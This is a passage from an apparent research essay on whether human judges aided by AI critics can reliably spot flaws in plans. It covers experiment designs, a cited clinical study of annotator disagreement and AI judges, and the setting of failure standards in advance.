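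An experiment could test both views by giving judges true and false objections to the same plans. Suppose judges working alone reject 30% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, a difference of 20 points. If they accept 90% of true objections and 20% of false ones, a difference of 70 points, checking objections is clearly easier than judging plans. If they accept 90% of true objections but also 75% of false ones, they are mostly trusting the critic.

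The experiment should also include serious flaws that the critic misses. If judges with the aid catch these as often as judges without it, that would favour the first view, especially if the result held as planners and critics became more capable. If they catch fewer, the critic has partly replaced their judgement. The evidence could also be mixed, because judges may check each of the critic's objections well and still stop looking for others.

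Evidence is mixed on whether people can check AI critiques themselves. Raters could check objections to a summary against the passage, but even experienced engineers struggled to check comments on code in a large project. Many objections to plans are probably more like the code comments, because checking them requires knowledge from outside the plan.

### From code and facts to plans

The ways people respond to aids probably carry over to plans much better than the sizes of the effects. Searching less and accepting fluent but wrong explanations don't seem specific to code or facts, and people in the household-robot tasks similarly drifted towards the AI's answer. The figures carry over less well because how many flaws a critic finds depends on the model and the material, and how many of its findings people accept depends on how easily they can check them.

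Plans also raise disagreements that no test or source can settle, such as whether four hours without electronic records would be acceptable. Even a simulation that meets the independence condition doesn't settle this, because people can agree on what would happen and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

These disagreements can be large in medical decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases to AI systems one stage at a time, and the systems recommended tests and treatment using only the information available by then. In a pilot study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds judged the same 50 decisions, all of which an AI judge had flagged as errors. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

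| Question about the decision | Agreement among the ten annotators |
|---|---|
| Did it contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Was it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

On the last question, the annotators agreed barely more often than if they had answered at random. The sample contained only suspected errors, which may have lowered these figures, since clearly good decisions would be easier to agree on. But agreement was also weak in the main study, which covered a much broader sample. On a similar scale, it was 0.28 for whether decisions were clinically valid and 0.23 for how harmful they could be. Agreement was much higher, at 0.63, on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but the decisions leading to the diagnosis are the part that resembles a plan.

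An AI judge doesn't remove the disagreement. The one in this study rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. An organisation that used this AI to measure a critic's catch rate would count many flaws that the physicians didn't consider unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a safety rate as relative to a stated standard. They had three annotators rate each decision independently and sent the widest disagreements to a senior physician.

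The study also tested how the AI system responds to objections. When the system was told only that its decision had been rejected, it fixed the original error 24.8% of the time, about as often as with no feedback (24.0%). A correction that explained the problem and what to do instead raised the rate to 73.6%. But a new, potentially unsafe problem followed within two stages in 30.2% of these cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. A model wrote the corrections, and the annotators considered 72% of them clinically valid. A judge who has a plan revised after a good critique therefore needs to judge the whole plan again, including the parts that were sound before.

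The clinic could reduce disagreement by deciding what counts as a failure before it sees any plan. For example, it might require that staff always have allergy records but allow appointments to run up to an hour late. A plan that left no working records on Monday would then be flawed by the clinic's own standard, whatever each reviewer thought of the risk. Such rules won't cover everything, and people will still disagree about how likely a failure is.

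Researchers who test aids on plans face the same difficulty. Counting only flaws that every expert recognises would make catch rates easier to interpret. But those flaws are likely to be more obvious, so the results could overstate how well judges would do with contested ones.
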